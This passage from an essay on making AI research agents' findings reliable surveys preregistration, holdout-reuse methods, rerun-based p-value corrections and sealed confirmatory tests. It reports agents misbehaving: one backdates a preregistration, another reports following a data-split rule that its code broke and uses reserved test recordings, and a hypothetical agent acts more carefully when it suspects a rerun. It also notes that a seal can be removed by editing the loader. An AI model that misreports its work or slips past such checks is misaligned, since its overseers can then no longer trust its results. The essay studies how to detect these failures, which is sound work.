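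Checks that are easy to run can also create work for people. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used a language model to rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, or 78%, and somebody has to decide which discrepancies matter. Code written by agents can be especially slow to review. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, report that agents scored 77% to 81% on a test that their World Bank team uses to hire research assistants, but that the agents' code was complex and the reasons for their analytical decisions were unclear.

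*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an agent that worked from preregistered plans with an AI reviewer. Claude designed, ran and wrote up the studies under one person's direction. A model from another company then reran the analyses and checked every sentence of the reports against the records. Even so, Claude registered one analysis a day after computing the result, in a document that said the registration came first. The author later withdrew the document. In another study, Claude collected 384 readings on the wrong program. The automated checks passed because they tested only whether the code was identical in every condition, and every condition used the same wrong program.

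A simple script could catch a late registration by comparing time stamps, but a reviewer can catch the wrong program only by understanding what the experiment was supposed to measure. AI will probably reduce the time spent on routine comparisons well before it removes the need for such judgment, so a reviewer's time may remain the main bottleneck for important findings.

### Does preregistration work for human researchers?

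These drawbacks are worth accepting only if plans make findings more reliable, and the evidence from human research is mixed. Vaccaro points to early evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Plans might produce this pattern by preventing researchers from selecting lucky results. But it may also arise because researchers who preregister are more careful to begin with or test different kinds of hypotheses.

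One way to reduce this problem is to match each preregistered study with a similar one that was not preregistered. The psychologist Luke Conway cites a study that compared 193 such pairs and found that preregistration had not improved scientific reporting. Conway at first wondered whether psychology should abandon preregistration. Its defenders then sent their best evidence, and Conway concedes in *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration* (2026) that it can play a small but important part in quality control. Conway still doubts that psychology ever had a replication crisis serious enough to justify making preregistration central.

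The matched study gives good reason not to assume that a registered plan improves research by itself. It doesn't settle whether the preregistered findings were more likely to be true, as opposed to better reported. Conway similarly argues that the evidence on the other side relies on the wrong measures of good science. The work that Cummins and colleagues review suggests that plans might have little effect because many are too vague to rule anything out and few reviewers check whether the researchers followed them.

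Registered reports address both weaknesses. The journal sends the plan to reviewers before the experiment and, if they approve it, promises to publish the paper whatever the result. The researchers then have less reason to look for a significant finding, and the reviewers have read the plan closely enough to notice gaps. The evidence that this reduces publication bias and improves quality is clearer than it is for preregistration alone. Registered reports are also slower, because researchers who want to use the reviewers' advice have to wait for it before they start.

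Evidence from biology is thinner. *Preregistration Works* reports that preregistered animal studies had better reporting and internal validity and followed their protocols more closely. However, Grinschgl, Haji and colleagues note in *PREreview of Preregistration Works* that the comparison includes only 22 preregistered papers. In the 2026 *PLOS Biology* perspective *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?*, Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues argue that preregistration can make published research more credible but that few life scientists use it. They ask what limits its use and whether a different format would suit experimental biologists better.

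It is hard to know how far the evidence from human studies applies to research agents. There is reason to expect preregistration to work better for agents, though nobody has shown that it does. An agent can write its plan as a program and run exactly that program on the new data, which would prevent many of the accidental departures from the plan seen in human studies. The benefit could also be larger because an agent may try hundreds of analyses where a person tries a few.

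The value of a plan also depends on who will use the finding. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) models an analyst who chooses which statistics to report to someone else, such as a drug company reporting to a regulator. The regulator sees only what the company reports, so it has good reason to want a plan made in advance. An agent that uses a result only to choose its next experiment needs a plan less, because that experiment will soon show whether the result was misleading.

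### Vaccaro's case for preregistration and the objections to it

Vaccaro's position paper, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the fullest case for preregistration in this area. It concerns experiments that people run, so applying it to research agents requires a further inference. Like Simmons and colleagues, Vaccaro leaves researchers free to explore as long as they label the results as exploratory. They may also depart from a plan if they disclose and justify the change. She admits that plans require more thought at the start and sometimes oblige researchers to report an analysis they now consider inferior, but she considers these drawbacks less serious than a literature whose false-positive rate nobody can know.

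Some researchers think that cheap experiments make plans pointless. Horton and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of planning in advance. Vaccaro replies that low costs make plans more necessary, because researchers can keep trying variants until one works. She compares this with reviews of published studies. Anyone can reanalyze those studies at almost no cost, and researchers now commonly register their reviews. Statisticians face the same problem when they test their methods on simulated data. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study*, point out that statisticians' freedom to choose the kind of data, the competing methods and the measure of success can make the results less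 credible.

Horton and colleagues have a point when readers actually repeat the experiment, since a dollar spent on an independent repeat may be worth more than one spent on careful planning. But a repeat with the same prompt and model mostly confirms the effect for that prompt and model. If a researcher chose the prompt from dozens because it gave a striking result, the repeat will give a striking result too, and readers may still wrongly believe that the effect is general.

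Researchers could also search widely and then preregister only the version that worked. Vaccaro would address this by requiring them to disclose their pilot tests, though a dishonest researcher could still leave those out. A research agent normally searches first and then registers the best version, which does no harm as long as the test data are new.

Many machine-learning researchers care more about prediction than about significance tests, and may see preregistration as a tool for a kind of statistics they don't use. Vaccaro answers that a plan can just as well specify an accuracy measure, a split of the data and a threshold for success. Others would rely on publishing code, which lets anyone reproduce the final result but doesn't show what the researchers tried before it. Few reviewers have the time or money to test the alternatives.

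That reply is somewhat weaker for research agents, because they can log their failures automatically. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes keeping a short record, during the work, of the choices that AI helped to make. This would take little effort and wouldn't restrict the search, but like any log, the record wouldn't replace a test on new data.

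The pace of AI publishing is another obstacle to registered reports. Some years ago, the computer scientist Gundersen found that none of the twenty leading AI journals accepted them, as he reported in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Most AI research appears at conferences with one deadline and one round of review, and researchers hurry to publish a new idea before someone else does. Registered reports add a round of review, which fits poorly with the conference schedule and with the hurry to publish. Gundersen nevertheless found no good argument against using them for confirmatory experiments, and thought that journals should offer them.

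The objection that is hardest to answer without many more runs is that any single plan is arbitrary. A method may work with one model and one set of prompts but not with others, and a preregistered test of one combination cannot reveal this. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, adds that when many teams compete for novelty, each has a reason to register a design that differs from the published ones. If results depend on small details of the design, these studies will contradict one another even if each is done carefully. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of models and prompts and a rule for combining the results. That would give a much better idea of how general a finding is, but every combination adds run time. With three models and five prompts, ten two-hour runs for each combination would take 300 hours. The confirmatory test, which added 2.5% to an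 800-hour search when it covered one combination, would then add 37.5%.

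## Can exploratory results be made reliable without a separate test?

A separate test uses data, computing time and sometimes a reviewer's attention, so agents would need much less of these if some exploratory findings were reliable without one. Some psychologists and philosophers think they can be, since they doubt that seeing the data before forming a hypothesis in itself weakens the evidence. Computer scientists and economists have developed methods that let researchers search freely and either limit or measure how much the search distorts the result.

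### The dispute over the distinction

Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, accept the usual rule that a result can't support a hypothesis if the argument for that hypothesis already relies on the result. They argue that enforcing this rule doesn't require a time stamp, because readers can check the published argument for circularity. Suppose a psychologist sees a surprising difference between two groups and then realizes that an established theory implies it. In their view, the difference still supports the theory because, although it prompted the deduction, the deduction doesn't rely on it. A researcher can also form a hypothesis from one result and test it on another from the same data, if the two results are statistically independent. Rubin and Donkin claim only that some exploratory tests are more convincing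 than some confirmatory ones, for instance when an unforeseen problem makes the planned analysis unsuitable.

Checking whether an explanation relies on the result works poorly against forking paths. In Gelman and Loken's example, theory could explain the pattern whether it appeared among men or among women. Neither explanation relies on the result, so both pass the check, but which one the researcher writes depends on the data. A language model can produce such explanations in seconds. When an agent keeps a training method because it got the best score, that score is the only argument for the method, so by Rubin and Donkin's rule it can't also serve as a test.

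Rubin (2017) also rejects the view that p-values lose their meaning in exploratory work. He argues that researchers should count the tests they run on the same null hypothesis, not the different hypotheses they test. *Don't Interfere with my Art*, a blog post that Wagenmakers co-wrote, argues instead that explorers may compute any statistic they like but should present it as something for readers to ignore. The zero-effect experiment suggests that each side is partly right. GPT-6-Luna's programs had the correct error rate on new data, so each p-value was valid for its own test. But because the agent habitually led with significant results, readers could not use those p-values to tell which findings were real.

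In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), the philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her defense of preregistration on how severely a hypothesis was tested, not on timing as such. She argues that a hypothesis has passed a severe test if the method would very probably have given a less favorable result had the hypothesis been false. Searching usually makes a test less severe, because a wide search often finds something favorable when nothing is there. Preregistration helps outsiders judge how likely such a false finding was.

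By this standard, some hypotheses found by searching do pass severe tests. Mayo's example is a search of a DNA database for a criminal's profile. Suppose an innocent person has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, and the police search a million profiles. The chance of any false match is about one in a thousand, so a match is strong evidence despite the search. A search through 150 changes, each tested at the 5% level, would not meet this standard. Like the DNA match, the very large gain in the weak-to-strong study is unlikely to be due to luck, though this does not rule out other errors.

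Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, replies that Mayo's is only one account of severity. The philosopher Karl Popper measured it by the ratio

$$\frac{p(e \mid h, b)}{p(e \mid b)},$$

where $e$ is the evidence, $h$ the hypothesis and $b$ the background knowledge. The number of hypotheses a researcher tried doesn't enter into it. Popper relied on other scientists to attack a biased researcher's favorite theory, but agents can produce findings faster than people can criticize them.

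Advocates of preregistration often let researchers change a plan that turns out not to suit the data. Rubin's other objection is that the error rate of such a procedure is unknown, because nobody can say how often different data would have led to different changes. This is a good argument against loosely followed plans, but it doesn't apply when a program fixed in advance runs the whole test.

Exploration may also complement testing. According to *Exploratory analysis and the expected value of experimentation*, good exploratory analysis shows how much an experiment on a particular hypothesis would be worth.

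Mayo's criterion suggests judging exploratory findings by finding out how often the same search would have produced an equally good result by accident. This is nearly impossible with human researchers, because they can't forget what they have seen. *Don’t Interfere with my Art* remarks that a robot could reset itself to its state before it saw the data. Researchers can do much the same with an agent by starting a fresh copy.

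### Limiting what the agent learns

One way to prevent selection is to hide the outcome while the agent chooses its analysis. *Don’t Interfere with my Art* describes a study in which the modeler received data with the main outcome shuffled, so they could choose a suitable model but couldn't adjust it to get a desired result. Similarly, an agent could write its program using shuffled data and then run it once on the real data, without needing any extra data. This suits a question such as whether a treatment works, but not a search for a better training method, because there the agent needs real scores to decide what to try next.

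When scores have to guide the search, a program can control the agent's access to the held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues, 2015) describes one such program, Thresholdout. The agent explores a training set freely and submits each idea to Thresholdout, which scores it on both the training set and the holdout. If the two scores agree to within a threshold, the program returns the training score, so the agent learns little about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout score and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program stops answering when the budget runs out.

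Both the comparison and the returned holdout score include random noise. This makes the program differentially private, which means that changing one item in the holdout barely changes the probability of any answer. An agent that can hardly detect individual items can't fit its method to them. For a holdout of $n$ items, noise of scale $\sigma$ and a budget of $B$ disagreements, the privacy parameter is

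$$\frac{2B}{\sigma n},$$

and a smaller value means stronger protection. A larger holdout therefore allows more disagreements at the same level of protection. The idea builds on *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), in which the same group formulated the general problem of keeping results valid when each analysis depends on earlier ones.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that Thresholdout can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses, a limit that grows with the square of the holdout's size. It proposes an alternative that answers only yes or no and works for a wider range of hypotheses. Scientists would explore other data and use this alternative to confirm hypotheses before publication, so it is still a separate test, though many findings can share it.

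*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) also reduces the feedback to a single yes or no, but uses it to guide the search. Machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, which could in theory have made the scores misleading. But when other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and the larger image collection ImageNet, accuracy fell but most improvements carried over. Bertran and colleagues wanted to explain why. They suspected that successful methods are simple enough to describe briefly, and so can't depend much on chance features of one dataset.

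In their one-bit design, the search goes as follows:

1. The researchers set a maximum number of submissions, $T$, and a maximum number of improvements, $K$, before anyone looks at the validation data.
2. The agent trains a model on the training data and submits it.
3. A program scores the model on the validation data and tells the agent only whether it beat the best so far.
4. The agent uses that answer to choose its next experiment, and the search ends when it reaches either limit.

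The agent can still change course after every answer, but it learns very little about the validation data. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, the first submission always counts as an improvement, and the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49. That allows about 14 million sequences of answers up to the seventh improvement. In principle, someone could list the model the agent would produce after each sequence without looking at the validation data. The validation score would then be an ordinary test of each model on that list, and the margin of error would only have to be wide enough to cover them all at once.

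For the $j$-th improvement, the margin is

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of validation items, $N_j$ is the number of possible sequences, and $\delta_j$ is the chance of error allowed for that improvement. Bertran and colleagues divide a total of 5% equally among the seven. With 5,000 validation items, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. Having 14 million possible models only doubles the margin, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm.

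A separate test is still more precise. If the researchers kept 2,500 of the 5,000 items for one test of the winning model, the same kind of bound would give a margin of 2.7 points, although the agent would have fewer items to search with. The one-bit margin also grows as the search gets longer. With 700 submissions and 20 improvements, as in Karpathy's two-day run, it would reach about 9.6 points at the last improvement. Bertran and colleagues give a tighter version of the bound that helps when accuracy is high. On CIFAR-10, where the agent reached 94%, it reduces the margin from 4.7 points to at most 2.5.

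Bertran and colleagues tested restricted feedback on eight datasets, which included census records, images, text and people's preferences between chatbot answers. On all eight, agents with one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification datasets, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, which was within the margins of error. One-bit feedback therefore looks like a precaution that sacrifices little performance, but it can't confirm a gain of half a point on a dataset of this size.

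### Rebuilding the result from a short description

Bertran and colleagues also tested whether an agent that sees full scores ends up with a method simple enough to describe briefly. After the search, a second agent read the records and described the winning method in at most 64 or 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A fresh agent, the "reproducer", then built the model from scratch using this description and the training data, without the validation data, code or log. All the agents were copies of Claude Opus.

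The reproducer should match the original gain if it came from a good method. If the gain came from chance features of the validation set, a few dozen tokens could hardly convey them, and the reproducer would have no validation data to exploit.

Reproducers given 32-token descriptions came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, on 38 of the 41 successive improvements the searches produced. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the descriptions left out important details. One language model had about 30 unusual design choices, and reproducers matched its performance from a 16-token description but not from an eight-token one. Reproducers given a blank description did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the descriptions conveyed useful information.

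Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave them direct access to the validation examples, told them to maximize validation accuracy regardless of the consequences, and in several cases made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. They flagged an improvement when a reproducer scored more than 5% below the original. With 128-token descriptions, this rule flagged all 38 cases of overfitting (100% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 improvements (91% specificity).

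These results are less reassuring for ordinary searches, because the agents overfit crudely, typically by training on the validation examples. Picking the luckiest of many noisy scores causes a smaller error that the rule might miss. In the earlier worked example, luck raised the winner's score from 80% to 82.6%. A reproducer would score about 80%, a gap of roughly 3%, so the finding would pass.

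The mathematical guarantee doesn't fill this gap. For a string of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation items, the margin is about 20 percentage points, because the bound has to hold for every possible string of that length. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the original. Successful reproduction is therefore evidence that a method is simple and doesn't depend on seeing the validation data, but not a precise estimate of how well it works.

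### Correcting a p-value by rerunning the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues let the agent search freely, then estimate how strongly its choice of analysis depended on the result. They run the agent once on the full data and keep its program and its p-value, $u$. They then draw many random subsamples, often a tenth of the data each, and run the program on each one. A subsample is favorable if its p-value is at most $u$ and unfavorable otherwise. A fresh copy of the agent gets the original prompt and one subsample and chooses its own analysis. It sees a description of the original analysis only after making that choice, and then judges whether the two match.

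Let $a_1$ be the share of reruns on favorable subsamples that choose the original analysis, and $a_0$ the share on unfavorable ones. The correction multiplies the p-value by

$$\lambda = \frac{a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}.$$

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often on favorable and unfavorable subsamples, $\lambda$ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. On Card and Krueger's minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported that raising the minimum wage had increased employment, with a p-value of 0.025. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of reruns on favorable subsamples and 7.2% on unfavorable ones, so $\lambda$ is about 1.7 and the corrected p-value is 0.043. Because the number of reruns was limited, Gunsilius and colleagues also computed an upper bound for the corrected p-value. The bound was 0.052, so their cautious test did not count the result as significant.

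The correction worked well on data without effects. On the simulated trials, it reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%. On data from published experiments, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. The typical multiplier in the simulated trials was 19, so a finding would need a p-value below about 0.003 to remain significant.

The correction also discards real findings. The table shows how often each approach gave a significant result in the simulated trials.

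| Effect of the program on employment | Agent's own p-value | After correction | Agent's program on new data | One test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 5.1% | 4.1–5.9% | 5% by design |
| 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 67.9% | 78.8% |
| 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

When the true effect was 6.2 points, running the agent's program once on a new dataset of the same size confirmed the agent's finding more often than the correction did, and it needed no further agent runs. The correction is therefore most useful when new data are unavailable, as with a survey that nobody can repeat.

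The reruns can require a lot of computation. Gunsilius and colleagues used 240 or 640 reruns per finding in the simulated trials and 3,000 for the minimum-wage data. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as to run it, so they sort the subsamples before using any agent time on them.

The correction is valid only under several assumptions:

- The agent's program does what the agent says it does, and the agent correctly judges whether two analyses match.
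- The agent's choices depend on the results in much the same way on a subsample as on the full data. This could fail if an effect is visible only in the larger dataset.
- The agent chooses the original analysis often enough for the reruns to measure. In 19 of 99 simulated trials without an effect, none did, so there was no estimate and the test counted the finding as not significant.
- The data consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries. Time series and spatial data are outside the method's scope.
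- The researcher wrote the prompt without seeing the data and didn't steer the agent during its work.

The last assumption often fails in everyday use of agents. When a researcher reads the first result and asks for another control variable, the analysis then depends on a human choice, which nobody can rerun.

A simpler check is to have many agents analyze the same data and flag any finding that differs from most of the others, but this is not enough. Agents that search in the same way can agree with one another and all be misled by the data. Gunsilius and colleagues show the problem with 811 analyses of the immigration data from agents with different political prompts. One finding by GPT-6-Luna looked unremarkable among them, yet when that analysis gave an equally favorable result, the agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose it as it was overall.

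### A logged search with a later check

Shin proposes a lighter protocol for economists that needs no reruns and lets the agent see its full score. Like the forecasting study, it uses a fixed scoring program, one editable script, a complete log and a single check on later data. The researcher also writes a contract that states the goal, the rules and the number of experiments.

The log is most useful for detecting when an agent has drifted from its task, though in these searches it could not have shown which result would hold up on later data. Shin asked for a better way to tune one forecasting method, and the contract told the agent, "Do not try to combine with other methods." But it also encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. All three searches began with tuning and later moved toward other methods. Run 2 moved far from the original method, with a system that ranked forecasters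 and corrected their biases, and it did best on the later data. Run 3 stayed closest to the original task and was the one that failed.

Shin says the protocol disciplines the search but not the statistical inference, and describes results on later data as a guardrail rather than proof. One reason is that a language model's training may have covered the same years as the later data. An agent whose model was trained on text about the pandemic recession could favor methods that cope with sudden shocks, even if its workspace contains no data from 2020.

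The protocol in effect still includes a separate test, because the frozen script and the scoring program fix in advance most of what a preregistered plan would have to specify. The main thing missing is a rule for what would count as success, which a researcher could add to the contract in a sentence.

### Errors that these methods miss

These methods are mainly meant to detect or limit overfitting and selection, and they don't check whether the measure is a good one. If the scoring program rewards the wrong thing, an agent can exploit it even with one-bit feedback. Short descriptions don't help either, because a trick can be easy to describe. Suppose the better answer in a dataset is usually the longer one. An agent could pass on the advice "choose the longer answer" in a few tokens, and a reproducer would get the same high score. The agents in the weak-to-strong study found patterns of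 this kind in the mathematics and coding data. The replay correction has a similar limit, because it can restore the meaning of a p-value without fixing a badly chosen outcome.

The guarantees also apply only to the population the data came from. Bertran and colleagues assume that the validation items are a random sample of the cases of interest, and Gunsilius and colleagues draw their subsamples from the original dataset. Neither method could show whether a training method that works on small models also works on large ones, or whether a forecasting rule will still work after the economy changes. Shin's check on later data can reveal such a failure, but only for the years it covers.

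Rerunning an agent also requires the copy to behave as the original did. In early trials, Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents noticed when the sample size in the codebook didn't match the data and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. The researchers then adjusted the codebook for each subsample and kept the agents from seeing one another's work. Agents can also recognize famous data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs, but disguising the data barely changed its multiplier, which stayed close to 1.

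An agent's p-values would be harder to correct if it behaved more carefully whenever it suspected a rerun. Suppose it originally picked an analysis because the result looked good, but in the reruns it chose that analysis regardless of the result. The multiplier would be 1, and the original p-value would stand. Changing the model between the original run and the reruns could cause the same error, because the correction would then be based on the new model's habits.

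## What keeps a confirmatory test sealed from the agent?

A confirmatory test is worth little if the agent has already used the held-out data to choose its method or write its plan. In a sealed test, technical or institutional barriers keep the agent from accessing the held-out data until the method and analysis are frozen.

### Why a time stamp is weak protection

A psychologist who registers a plan in March and recruits participants in May can easily show that the plan came before the analysis, because the data didn't exist in March. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, argue that preregistration protects against p-hacking only if the data don't exist when the plan is registered. But a language model is available from the day of its release, and an experiment on it may take minutes. Within half an hour, an agent could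 run the experiment, read the result, register a plan that predicts it, and run the experiment again. Every time stamp would be accurate, and the record would show a plan followed by a successful test.

Comparing dates catches a late registration only if the first run left a record. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, describes a project with unusually good records, which used a text-adventure game to study how a test's design changes a model's claims about whether it has completed a quest. For the main series of games, Bronder committed the decision rules to the project's version history 18 seconds before starting the run. For an earlier series, Bronder drafted the rules while the games were running, but before reading any of the games.

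Bronder discloses both facts. Each run's log also identifies the exact version of the code it used and flags any uncommitted changes, so faking the order of events would mean fabricating logs of several hours of play. The logs are good evidence that the main run followed the committed rules, but they can't rule out an earlier, unlogged trial of the same experiment, which is the main worry when trials take little effort to run.

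### The layers of a seal

A stronger seal combines several barriers, because each one leaves a gap.

| Layer | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committed plan and code | Changing the hypothesis, analysis or success threshold after the test | The agent saw the data before it wrote the plan |
| Data outside the agent's workspace | Reading the test examples during the search | The agent learns about the data from repeated scores |
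| A single permitted opening | Adjusting the method to the test scores | Someone restarts the test under another name |
| A log of every start | Hiding failed or abandoned tests | Whoever controls the log leaves out a start |
| An outside holder of the data | Bypassing the barriers by someone who controls the computer | The holder is careless or has a stake in the result |

The scoring server in the weak-to-strong study, for example, hid the answers but did not limit how many times agents could test against them. A sealed version could run on a computer that the agents have no password for. It would accept one frozen method, record the attempt, return one score and then close.

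### A seal written into code

Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, built several of these layers into a project on neural networks that learn to predict fluid motion. Researchers can often read a physical quantity, such as the amount of swirling motion, from such a network's internal activity. Modgil tested whether this means the network has organized itself around the physics, using three preregistered studies of simulated two-dimensional flow. The project took about 70 hours of computing on one consumer graphics card.

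In the second and third studies, the seal worked as follows:

1. Modgil committed the hypotheses, the decision rules and the analysis code.
2. Modgil also committed a cryptographic hash of every trained model that the test would score. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, so swapping in a better model later would be obvious.
3. The program that loads the data would not open the test set unless the frozen evaluation script had set a flag and the named preregistration was committed and unmodified.
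4. The script opened the data once, and Modgil committed the output as it stood.

The first study had weaker safeguards. Modgil also opened its test data just once, but only a written rule prevented a second opening, and the plan identified the trained models by name, without hashes.

Modgil also tagged every result as confirmatory, exploratory or *post hoc*. A result is post hoc if Modgil chose the analysis or the interpretation after seeing the outcome, even if the numbers come from the sealed data. Opening a sealed test usually suggests new analyses, and without the tag a reader might assume that the seal covered them too.

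The committed rules made it harder to present a mixed result as a success. In the first study, the trained network clearly beat an untrained one on three of five measures of fluid structure, which was the required number. But the plan also required one of the three to be a particular measure of the flow's geometry, so that a network couldn't pass just by tracking the flow's strength. The network failed on that measure, and Modgil reported that the data did not support the hypothesis. In the third study, a method for finding an internal "dial" that controls the flow's shape worked in three of five new models and in neither control. The plan required success in four models, so the verdict was "partially supported".

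Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, used similar tags in a study of a language model that could stop early on easy questions to save computation. Pagadala compared a trained stopping rule with one based on the model's built-in signal, and scored both once on a sealed set of 8,517 questions. Each rule has settings that trade accuracy for speed. With the preregistered method for choosing these settings, the trained rule saved 5.3 percentage points more computation than the built-in one. With a second method, which the plan listed as a secondary analysis, it saved 2.2 points less. A researcher who was free to choose between the methods after the test could have reported either rule as the better one. Pagadala also labels the decision to emphasize one of the planned comparisons as post hoc, since a plan rarely determines which results the summary will feature.

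Modgil's seal prevents accidental or hasty openings, which may be common in long projects run by agents, but it would not stop a determined agent. Anyone with permission to edit the loading program could remove the check or set the flag by hand. The data also came from a simulator, so anyone with the code and the random seeds could in principle recreate the test set without opening the sealed copy.

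### Written rules that the code ignored

*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project in which an agent worked largely unsupervised on software to recognize songs at live concerts by the band Goose. Meiklejohn supplied the goal, the recordings and the rules. The agent proposed experiments, wrote and ran the code, interpreted the results and decided what to investigate next.

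One of the agent's rules was to keep training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split. But the agent had paired up recordings and then divided the pairs at random, so the same performance could appear with one partner in the training data and with another in the test data. The program could then score well by recognizing performances from the training data. When Meiklejohn corrected the split, the score fell, although some useful signal remained.

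Meiklejohn eventually abandoned this line of work and began again with a stricter written method, which reserved all 25 recordings of five songs for one final test. The agent still used 22 of them in development analyses while it was choosing its method. A label in a data file marked the recordings as reserved, but nothing prevented the agent from opening them. The new method also banned the first attempt's crude assumption that the first and last 90 seconds of a track are composed and the middle is improvised, but the agent's code made that assumption again.

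Deleting the old work did not fully remove it either. Meiklejohn later found 1,120 measurement files from the two abandoned attempts in storage outside the project folder. A later analysis had loaded 131 of them to calculate a threshold. They made little difference in this case, but such files could carry information about test data into a project that appears to have started fresh.

This is one person's account of one project, so we can't infer from it how often agents ignore such rules. But it does show that an agent's report of following a rule is poor evidence that its code followed it. Meiklejohn concludes that a natural-language instruction can describe a safeguard but cannot enforce one. The remedies Meiklejohn suggests are all automatic checks. The program should reject any split in which training and test data share a performance, keep reserved recordings inaccessible until someone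 records their release, and stop when the code contradicts the written method. The last check is the hardest to automate because a program would have to interpret the written method.

### Using a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose sealing the test by running it on a language model that is released only after the analysis has been registered. Their protocol is for research in which a model produces or labels the data. The researcher settles the prompts and settings on current models, then registers the full analysis and a rule for which future models qualify. When the first qualifying model comes out, the researcher runs the analysis on it. Nobody outside the company building the model can tune a prompt against it in advance, and a prompt tuned to get the desired answer from one model often fails to get it from the next.

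The rule for choosing the model has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researcher could skip an inconvenient release. It might name certain model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score. It should also cover awkward cases, such as a model that gives too many unusable answers.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed, so the true share was presumably zero. In the other, models read food diaries for two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The later day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful hack if a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or picked the later day at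 least 53% of the time.

On the next model released, 73.9% of the hacks in the review task and 72.7% in the diary task no longer worked. When the researchers assumed that a dishonest analyst would register the most promising combination, the protocol still blocked at least 60%. They then followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying release was xAI's Grok 4.20. Six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok.

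Seven cases are too few to estimate the rate well. If they were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to nearly 100%. The diary task also had a low threshold for a hack, 53% on 100 pairs, which a model guessing at random would reach almost a third of the time. Some of the hacks may therefore have been luck, which wouldn't be expected to repeat on another model. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold to detect small shifts.

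In both tasks, more than a quarter of the hacks carried over, so a future model is a weaker safeguard than a fresh random sample. Models from different companies may share some of the tendencies that a misleading prompt exploits. The protocol can also reject a true finding, because an effect can be real in an old model and absent in a new one. It is therefore better suited to claims about texts, people or models in general than about one model.

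The delay depends on when companies release models. Suppose each of four companies releases a qualifying model every four months, on unrelated dates. A researcher who accepts only one company's models would wait two months on average, but accepting all four companies' models would cut the average to about 24 days. Accepting several companies' models also gives better protection, since the share of blocked hacks could fall to around 50% when Thomas and colleagues limited the test to a single provider. Even 24 days is a long time for an agent that can finish the experiment in minutes. AI company employees with early access to a new model might not have to wait, but the model isn't unseen data for them.

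### The Discovery Certification Protocol

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal audit for research agents. The audit tests whether a result holds up on sealed data and whether the agent needed to do research to get it. Suppose an agent runs 87 experiments and produces a program with a high score. A sealed test can show that the program works, but a fresh copy of the same agent might write an equally good one from general knowledge, without any experiments.

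The main part of the Discovery Certification Protocol has three stages:

- **Registration.** Before the run, the claimant registers the task, the model, the tools, the budget and the baseline, as well as the rules for stopping, for choosing the final output and for analyzing the results.
- **Sealed scoring.** The agent commits its final output before anyone reveals the scores on the private test. To pass, the output must beat the baseline by a minimum amount set in advance, even at the lower end of the confidence interval.
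- **Recovery attempts.** Fresh agents try to match the score with the same model, tools and budget. They get the original starting information and the web pages the first agent read, but not its experimental results or any new measurements. If even one attempt comes within a small registered tolerance of the score, the claim of discovery fails.

If every recovery attempt fails, the audit calculates how high the true success rate could still be. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt matches the score. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 96 fail is $(1-p)^{96}$. Setting this to 1% and solving for $p$ gives

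$$p = 1 - 0.01^{1/96} \approx 0.047.$$

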